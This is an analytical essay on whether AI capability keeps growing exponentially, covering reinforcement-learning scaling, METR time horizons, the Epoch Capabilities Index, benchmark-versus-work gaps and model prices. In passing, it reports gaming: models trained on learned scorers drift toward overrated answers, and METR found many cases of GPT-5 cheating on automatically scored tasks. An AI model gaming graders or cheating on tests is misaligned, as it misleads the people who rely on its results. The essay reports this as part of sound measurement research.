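Reinforcement learning at first used little compute compared with pretraining. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, it used only 3.75% as much. OpenAI then increased the amount more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. The table shows why later increases add far more to total compute than early ones did. It sets pretraining compute at 1 and multiplies reinforcement-learning compute by ten at each step.

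| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord thought that the other leading developers were close behind, and that one more tenfold increase would end cheap growth.

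Ord also estimated how little each increase in reinforcement learning improves performance. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. That is half the slope for longer reasoning, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training, compared with 100 times as much inference. The results for o3 fit this estimate, as its score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. He then estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times more pretraining compute, would require a million times more reinforcement learning. For a model like Grok 4, that much training would use five years of the world's electricity.

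The estimate of a million is much less certain than the slopes. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the scale. He calls the comparison with GPT generations an educated guess. The slopes also come from a few models from one company, tested mostly on one mathematics contest.

If Ord's slope is right, slower growth in compute would reduce the gains without ending them. In the middle of the range, ten times as much reinforcement learning adds about 15 percentage points. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of a developer's training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, perhaps fourfold a year, which would add about 9 points a year. Its rapid growth from almost nothing to a large share of training can happen only once. A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that if this rapid growth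 ended soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

Later evidence is more favourable to continued progress. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump in measured capability in 2024, and Epoch AI found that they also improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's study of Anthropic found faster progress after October 2025 and, in Mowshowitz's summary, no strong diminishing returns. If the gains had come only from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale, they should have faded once it caught up. In nostalgebraist's less encouraging comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, each company sped up once and then progressed at a roughly steady pace. That looks like a lasting increase in speed, with no sign that reinforcement learning keeps adding to it.

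Two of Ord's premises have also held up poorly. He wrote that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretrained models have improved markedly since GPT-5.3, which gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. He also assumed that large gains would need vastly more training compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total. If pretraining took 10²⁵ of these, the order of magnitude Ord had in mind, reinforcement learning could have used at most nine times as many. Much of the gain must therefore have come from better methods, which his slopes do not measure.

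Longer reasoning has a similar problem if each improvement depends on spending more per request. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, the preprint version of Ord's essay, concludes that most future gains from these methods will require many times more reasoning tokens. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that higher spending per request explains recent progress. A comment there suggests comparing how quickly inference costs double with how quickly the time horizon doubles. It is reasonable for a model to cost twice as much to run on a task that is twice as long, since a person would too. Growth would become unsustainable only if costs kept rising faster than task length.

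### Work that a program cannot mark

The gains may be much smaller outside mathematics and programming. Those two subjects dominate the three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration, and programs can easily check answers in both. Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. WeirdML is also scored automatically, but it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on those conditions in training. The gains may therefore not carry over fully even to other programming work, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison.

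Much professional work has no quick test of success. A program can't reliably decide whether a legal argument is persuasive, a research question is worth years of study or a manager has handled a dispute well. Developers can ask people to rate answers and then train a second model to predict the ratings, so they don't need a person to score every answer. They can also have a model criticise answers or mark them against written criteria. But the model being trained learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers the scorer overrates. If the scorer gives higher marks to long, confident answers, training will produce longer and more confident answers whether or not they are better.

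Khatri and colleagues suggest further research on rewarding useful steps as well as the final result, so that a long task provides more than one piece of feedback. They also suggest studying scoring models that reason at length before giving a mark, although these use more compute. Villalobos and colleagues expected that models would eventually have to learn from users' messages and real experiments to go beyond what people already know.

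Real-world experience is slow to collect, and people can't always repeat it. A company cannot try 16 versions of the same merger and reward the best one, and the result of a single attempt may take years to appear and depend partly on luck. A simulation can provide as many attempts as the training needs, but the model learns what works in the simulation, which may differ from what works in the real world.

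## Whether measured capability grows exponentially

Two long-running measures of model capability show different growth patterns. METR's time horizon, which measures capability in minutes of human work, has grown exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures it in points, has risen in a nearly straight line, with a steeper slope since 2024. The two measures cover many of the same models, so the difference comes mainly from their scales.

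### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals do most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

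ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% time horizon, p is one half and the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

A model with an α of 4.14 and a β of 0.6 has a time horizon of 2^6.9 minutes, or about two hours. Under the formula, it has a 77% chance of succeeding on a half-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task. If a buyer needs it to succeed 80% of the time, the longest suitable task is one that takes a person about 24 minutes.

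A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is closer to the share of such tasks a model can do than to its chance of success on each one. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always completed about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome, whereas the standard formula would predict about 60%.

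A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem reveals the next.

### The record since 2019

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
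|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (date of estimate) | 16 hours or more | 8.5–55 hours |

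From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew about 200-fold in less than three years. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a seven-month doubling time and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks, raising the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The revision left the estimate of the long-run doubling time unchanged but shortened the estimate of the recent one.

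| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

Part of this change came from the choice of tasks. With the revised set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the measured doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as on how fast AI improves.

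Forecasters have struggled to anticipate the recent pace. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. A few weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours, already half that long. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast felt much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning ends.

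The recent estimates are imprecise because METR has few tasks that the best models fail and often has to guess how long those tasks take people. In the January set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's calculation treats the time a human takes on each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the calculation with uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised individual time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

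The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If those people finished faster than a typical professional would, METR's horizons for recent models would be too low, and the true growth would be faster than its estimate.

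In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated the chart with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that requires judgment.

### How the ECI combines many tests

The ECI covers a wider range of abilities than METR's tasks. It combines scores from different tests, even though no model has taken all of them. If models A and B take an easy test, and B and C take a hard one, B's two scores show how much harder the second test is. A researcher can then compare A with C even though they took different tests.

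For an index of mathematics tests that it built in the same way, Epoch AI gives this formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

p = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a question with b = 140 and a = 0.1, a model with θ = 130 has a 27% chance of answering correctly, one with θ = 140 has a 50% chance, and one with θ = 150 has a 73% chance.

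The formula depends only on the difference between θ and b, so the scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The 20-point gap reflects a real difference in test results, but it doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

The scores rose faster after developers introduced reasoning models. They rose about 6 points a year from GPT-4 (125.8 in March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (137.2 in February 2025), one of the last leading models without built-in reasoning. Among reasoning models, they rose about 16 points a year from o1-preview, OpenAI's first, to Gemini 3 Pro (154.0 in November 2025). Measured from the full o1, released three months after o1-preview, the rise was about 13 points a year.

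Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has grown 90% faster since April 2024, and that the time horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. These dates only loosely match the arrival of reasoning models, since OpenAI released o1-preview in September, five months after the ECI's growth sped up. Models without built-in reasoning had already raised the ECI record in spring 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3, compared with 127.3 for April's version of GPT-4 Turbo. But the uncertainty ranges for those two scores overlap heavily, so the exact month when the ECI's growth sped up is uncertain.

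### The same progress on two scales

GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 appear in both records. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ECI rose by 15.8 points and the time horizon grew 17-fold. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 8.4 points and the time horizon grew 3.6-fold. In both cases, each doubling of the time horizon went with a rise of four to five ECI points.

Steady progress on the ECI is therefore roughly exponential progress in time horizon. Decibels work similarly. Each extra 10 decibels means ten times the intensity, so a noise that rises linearly in decibels rises exponentially in intensity.

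METR's formula puts a model's horizon at 2^(α/β) minutes, where α is the model's ability. With β at 0.6, every increase of 0.6 in α doubles the horizon. If α rises by a constant amount each year, the same results form a straight line when plotted as α and an exponential curve when plotted as minutes.

Neither chart can show whether capability itself grows exponentially. That claim requires an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). Temperature has such a scale, since one degree is the same step anywhere on a thermometer. Lewis argues that AI capability has none, because every available measure is only related to capability, and equal gains on a measure may reflect unequal gains in capability. A five-point gain on a test could be trivial, or it could turn an unusable system into one that replaces a department.

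"Exponential" can still meaningfully describe growth in a quantity with units of its own, such as task length. METR's data support the claim that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every four months since 2023. Task length also has some economic meaning, because a business that pays by the hour pays about twice as much for a job that takes twice as long.

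### Which curve predicts best

Even on one agreed scale, it is hard to tell whether growth is steady or accelerating. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and the machine-learning test WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. This is stricter than checking how closely a curve fits the data used to draw it, because a flexible curve can fit random noise and still predict badly.

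The slowest-growing candidate was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Because the curves describe the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means that the time horizon itself grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that it grows superexponentially.

A single straight line did best on WeirdML. On the three measures that accelerated, a pair of straight lines predicted best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them. Several curves that keep getting steeper did about as well on each of the three. Epoch AI counted a curve among the best if leaving out a few results could have put it first, and by that standard the data could not determine a growth rate.

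These curves can stay close for years before they separate. The table compares a time horizon that doubles three times a year with one whose growth rate starts at two doublings a year and rises by one each year.

| Years elapsed | Steady doubling | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 512 | 1,448 |
| 5 | 32,768 | about 5.9 million |

In the first two years, the steady curve is at most 41% above the accelerating one, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in most individual time-horizon estimates. By year five, the accelerating curve is 181 times as high as the steady one.

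The shape of the curve is evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research. Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale would mean that reasoning models brought a faster exponential with a constant doubling time, which requires no such feedback. Strong feedback would make the doubling time shrink continuously. Anthropic's later acceleration, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), could be a second step, like the one in 2024, or part of a continuous acceleration. The two are hard to distinguish because two steps in two years look much like a smooth curve.

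### Ge's logistic curve and its missed ceiling

Ge and colleagues' logistic curve, with its inflection point on 6 June 2025, implied instead that growth had already begun to slow. Much of the difference from METR's result comes from how they measured error. METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which gives models with longer horizons more weight. METR originally estimated a horizon of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in Ge and colleagues' data. A 10% miss therefore counted about 1,000 times as much for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as for GPT-4.

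The fit therefore depended on a few recent models, whose horizons happened to rise in a nearly straight line. A logistic curve is almost straight around its inflection point, so the fitting procedure put the inflection point among those models. By their measure, the logistic curve had less than a tenth of the error of METR's exponential. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, because METR had chosen its curve to minimise a different error.

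They did not give a ceiling, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Doubling those figures puts the ceiling between three and four hours. METR later raised its estimates for several models of that period, by as much as 55% for GPT-5, and a matching increase could bring the ceiling to about five and a half hours.

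Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in the same month that the paper appeared. The bottom of its uncertainty range is close to the adjusted ceiling, so that estimate alone left a little doubt about whether the ceiling had been passed. Mythos Preview removed that doubt, since even the bottom of its range, 8.5 hours, is above the ceiling. The simple logistic curve failed within months as a forecast of where the time horizon would stop. METR had warned that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

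Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, their product of S-curves, and those results do not refute it. Its curve for the base model's ability inflects in November 2024, and its curve for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's November finding of continued exponential growth is evidence against the model. So is the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, which came well after growth in base ability starts to slow in the model. But a few months is a short test, especially when the best AI models are hard to measure.

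### What survives of the S-curve argument

The reasoning behind the second model does not depend on any fitted date. In its simplest form, Ge and colleagues' theorem concerns k technologies whose inflection points are a fixed time d apart:

f(x) = σ(x − d) · σ(x − 2d) · … · σ(x − kd)

Here x is time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Well below its inflection point, each factor grows almost exactly like e^x. Multiplying k such factors gives about e^(kx), so the product's exponential growth rate is k times that of a single factor.

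With three technologies and widely spaced inflection points, the growth rate starts at about 3. It falls to about 2 after the first technology levels off, to about 1 after the second, and almost to zero after the third. The total can rise a great deal before then, and its growth between any two successive inflection points looks close to exponential.

In the theorem's formula, the growth rate can only fall, because each factor grows more slowly over time and no new factors are added. But the time horizon and the ECI both began growing faster in 2024. The acceleration came from reasoning, a new source of growth. The fitted model can reproduce it because it adds the boost from reasoning only for models that have it.

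No later measurement contradicts the broader argument that exponential growth needs new methods to replace exhausted ones. But that argument cannot show when exponential growth will end, because nobody knows how many methods are still improving rapidly, how far they can improve or when the next one will arrive. Ge and colleagues leave the question of the next breakthrough to people who know the field.

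### Why tenfold jumps are not equally hard

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relation with a flexible one:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. It can curve, but it never falls as tasks get longer. METR's version is a straight line. The curve estimated from the data was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly harder for AI than shorter ones.

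A model that improves slightly can therefore cross this stretch quickly. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. The stretch matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, and some of the rapid growth in their horizons is due more to the tasks used in the test than to improvements in the models.

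To check whether the bend was just noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Two versions of their method beat a straight-line version on all 12 accuracy scores. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The advantage was usually too small to be certain for individual models, so the evidence comes from pooling all of them.

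They do not dispute that METR's estimates have grown exponentially. They found that their own estimates of ability, α, match METR's time horizons almost perfectly after rescaling, and more closely than their corrected time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be better evidence of a steady rise in ability than of the exact length of task a model can do.

This matters more as researchers extend the chart to longer work. The tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied take people up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows how f behaves for work that takes weeks or months. If a week-long task is barely harder for AI than a day-long one, a modest improvement in ability could greatly increase the time horizon. If it is far harder, the time horizon could almost stop growing even while models improve as fast as before.

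## Whether gains on tests carry over to ordinary work

Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks specify exactly what a model must produce, and a program checks whether it succeeded. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real jobs, and warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. The length of the test tasks a model can complete can therefore grow faster than its usefulness at work. In 2026, several organisations tried to measure the difference.

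### Why a test is easier than a job

METR designs its tasks to need no background knowledge, so that people and models can be compared fairly. The professionals it times are skilled but new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might need twenty minutes. Most real work also draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, which a model often lacks.

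An automatic score covers only what the grading program checks, so a model can pass by writing code that nobody else could maintain, or by cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases of cheating by GPT-5, and METR has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a time horizon. Developers also train their models on similar tasks, so scores may rise faster on tests than on work that doesn't resemble them.

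Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study. In later work, they did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. But Cotra found that agents did better on some very well-specified projects than their measured time horizons suggested.

### When people judge the results

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs automatic tests on the code it writes. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers of such projects would reject roughly half of the recent agents' changes that passed these tests. An agent that scores 80% would therefore produce an acceptable change about 40% of the time. METR adds that agents might do better with more careful instructions or with the reviewer feedback that human contributors normally get.

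METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's account of a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Both results can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth running.

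In the same month, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores. This result doesn't show how far short the models fell. A model could miss the standard every time and still save an employee half a day by producing a usable first draft.

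### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and ordinary work. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how well agents handle work inside the two companies. He compared the length of task that agents completed there 80% of the time with three estimates of the length expected from the benchmark trend. One estimate comes from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development.

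| Estimate of the 80% time horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the same model's ECI score | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Best model on 1 September 2026, calculated from ECI (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two multiples gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

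The companies' own reports support the direction of this result. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) found that the company's models do less well on tasks from employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. Its main figure, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Google's evidence is less direct because it concerns the speed of research rather than the length of tasks. Its safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research and says people remain involved even where AI automates parts of it.

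The size of the gap is much less certain, because the 26.7-hour figure is an untested extrapolation. If β is 0.6, as in the earlier example of METR's formula, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, eight times the 16-hour limit of METR's reliable measurements.

The largest multiples also compare the best model in the world with the different models that OpenAI and Google staff were using. If Naam used the same 12 minutes throughout, this mismatch accounts for the fourfold difference between 133 and 33. Naam lists the objection that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. Such a lead could inflate the 133 but not the 33, which compares OpenAI's models with their own scores. Outsiders can't make the same calculation for Anthropic's models because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

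A second objection is that the ECI might be a poor basis for the estimate. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to four or five ECI points, so the ECI would have to be off by 20 to 25 points to explain a 33-fold gap. That is at least as large as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The ECI could be somewhat misleading about long tasks, but probably not by that much.

The third objection, that some tasks are impossible, could explain more. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to get good results from an idea that doesn't work. Suppose that 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible requests to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.6, its 80% horizon would shrink to a fifth of its length, while its 50% horizon would fall by only a third. If 20% of requests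 were impossible, only an agent that never failed on the possible ones would have an 80% horizon.

OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. An 80% success rate at 12 minutes and a 46% rate at two to four hours imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, ten times the 80% horizon. METR's formula with the same β would make it only five times as long. Success at OpenAI therefore seems to depend less on a task's length and more on something else, perhaps whether the task is possible or what type of work it is. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. At 50% success, the gap between the same model's benchmark estimate and its internal horizon would be about 15-fold instead of 33-fold.

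The two horizons may also rest on different measures of human time. METR mostly timed newcomers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a September report on the same kind of data, used estimates of how long each task would take a person, and an AI classifier to decide whether the agent had succeeded. If those estimates assume someone who already knows OpenAI's systems, they will be shorter than METR's times for the same work. If such a person were five times as fast as a newcomer, that would account for a factor of five between the two horizons.

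A ratio of task lengths can also exaggerate the difference in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of lengths in METR's tasks over which difficulty barely rises. If OpenAI's work has a similar range, a small improvement could take agents from 12-minute tasks to 30-minute ones. These corrections overlap, so multiplying them would overstate their effect. Naam is probably right that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate the work an employee can safely hand over, but 133 is a poor estimate of how much.

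### Trials of programmers' productivity

Employers may care more about how much faster people work with an agent's help than about whether the agent can finish a job alone. Researchers can measure this speedup with a randomised trial. Programmers list the tasks they plan to do, and the researchers randomly choose which ones may be done with AI, then compare the times. Because the tasks are the programmers' own, the trial includes the unwritten knowledge and concern for quality that benchmarks leave out.

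METR's first trial, in 2025, found that AI slowed down experienced open-source programmers. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* puts the slowdown at 19%. The time horizon was then doubling every few months, so the trial was strong evidence that rising benchmark scores need not bring any immediate benefit, at least for experts working on code they know well.

METR began a longer repetition, which was under way when its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) came out. By February 2026 the results had changed direction, and the new data suggest that more recent models speed programmers up materially, according to METR's *Progress Report December–February 2026*. But METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable, for two reasons.

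Some programmers refused to take part in METR's trial, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to make that work faster and did not want to do it by hand. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks and AI would halve the time for five of them. AI would then save 25% of the total time. But if the programmer withholds four of those five tasks, the measured saving on the remaining six is only about 8%. METR therefore thinks the real speedup was probably larger than in its raw data.

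Trials that compare time per task also don't measure the gain from running several agents at once, as many programmers now do. If four agents work at the same time and each takes an hour to finish a task, the programmer completes four tasks in an hour, but the trial records an hour for each.

The best way to measure AI's benefit is to compare work done with and without it, but as AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it. METR has looked for other methods. In one, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate the most time that agents could have saved. Transcripts are easy to collect, but they don't record how long the same person would have taken without AI, so a researcher has to estimate it.

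### The pace of organisations

Even an agent that did an employee's work perfectly would not change an organisation overnight. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks was unsurprising.

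Suppose, for example, that a model can write a hospital's discharge letters as well as a doctor can. The hospital still has to connect it to patient records, decide who signs the letters, satisfy its insurer and reorganize the work of the staff who used to write them. Faster chips and better models do little to shorten most of these steps. On this view, AI's capability could double several times while its effect on the hospital barely changed.

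OpenAI's experience shows that an organisation can adopt AI much faster. In January 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used them only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 worth a day at customer prices. But OpenAI makes the agents, employs people who are keen to use them and does most of its work in software, so it is close to the fastest case imaginable. Kapoor and colleagues are more likely to be right about hospitals, courts and factories. Their argument is about AI's effects, not how long its capability can grow exponentially.

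### Whether the gap is constant or widening

A constant gap would matter little to a twenty-year forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if time horizons double every four months both on tests and at work, the horizon at work reaches each level about 20 months after the horizon on tests does. Even a factor of 133 means a delay of about 28 months.

A slower doubling time on ordinary work would matter far more. The table starts from OpenAI's 12 minutes and compares a four-month doubling time, which keeps the gap between tests and work constant, with an eight-month doubling time, which widens it.

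| Years elapsed | 80% horizon at work, constant gap | 80% horizon at work, widening gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1 | 1.6 hours | 34 minutes |
| 3 | 102 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 5 | about 6,550 hours | 36 hours |

After five years, the agent in the middle column can do a job that would take a person more than three working years, while the agent in the right column can only do one that would take just under a working week. The length of job each can do grows exponentially. Progress in real work can therefore be exponential even if the gap between tests and real work widens, but the benchmark's doubling time is then the wrong one to use for real work.

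Naam believes the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short test, since the trend predicts only one doubling in that time. The mix of tasks was also changing. OpenAI's September report describes researchers handing over longer and higher-level work as agents improved. If they also gave agents vaguer or harder one-hour jobs than before, the success rate on one-hour jobs could stay flat while the agents got better. On the other hand, researchers rarely delegate work they think an agent has no chance of finishing, which raises the measured success rate.

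OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, so agents were improving at real work as well as on tests. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. METR's research on other subjects gives some support to a constant gap between tests and ordinary work. It found similar exponential trends across subjects but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. But those trends come mainly from tests, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

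The evidence that models do much better on tests than on ordinary work is much stronger than the evidence that this gap is growing. A company could check whether it is growing by saving a few hundred real requests, running each new model on them, and having staff judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

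## Falling prices, open models and competition

The abilities that models already have can become a commodity no matter how slowly agents improve at ordinary work. For that to happen, prices must be low, buyers must be able to switch between suppliers, and using the models must not require specialist skill. Of these conditions, price has changed the most.

### The price of a fixed capability

Companies sell access to models by the token, usually quoting a price per million. Comparing these prices over time is misleading because the models keep getting better. Epoch AI therefore chose levels of performance on six benchmarks and tracked the lowest price for each level over about three years to early 2025. The table shows this price for GPT-4's original score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

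| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Its score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's line, fitted to all six prices and not just the first and last, gives 40-fold a year. After the first 14 months the price hardly moved, although the cheapest model got much better.

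Across all the levels, prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The highest rate is a yearly figure calculated from a line fitted to only seven months of prices. Between May and December 2024, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls were also the most recent, so they may not last.

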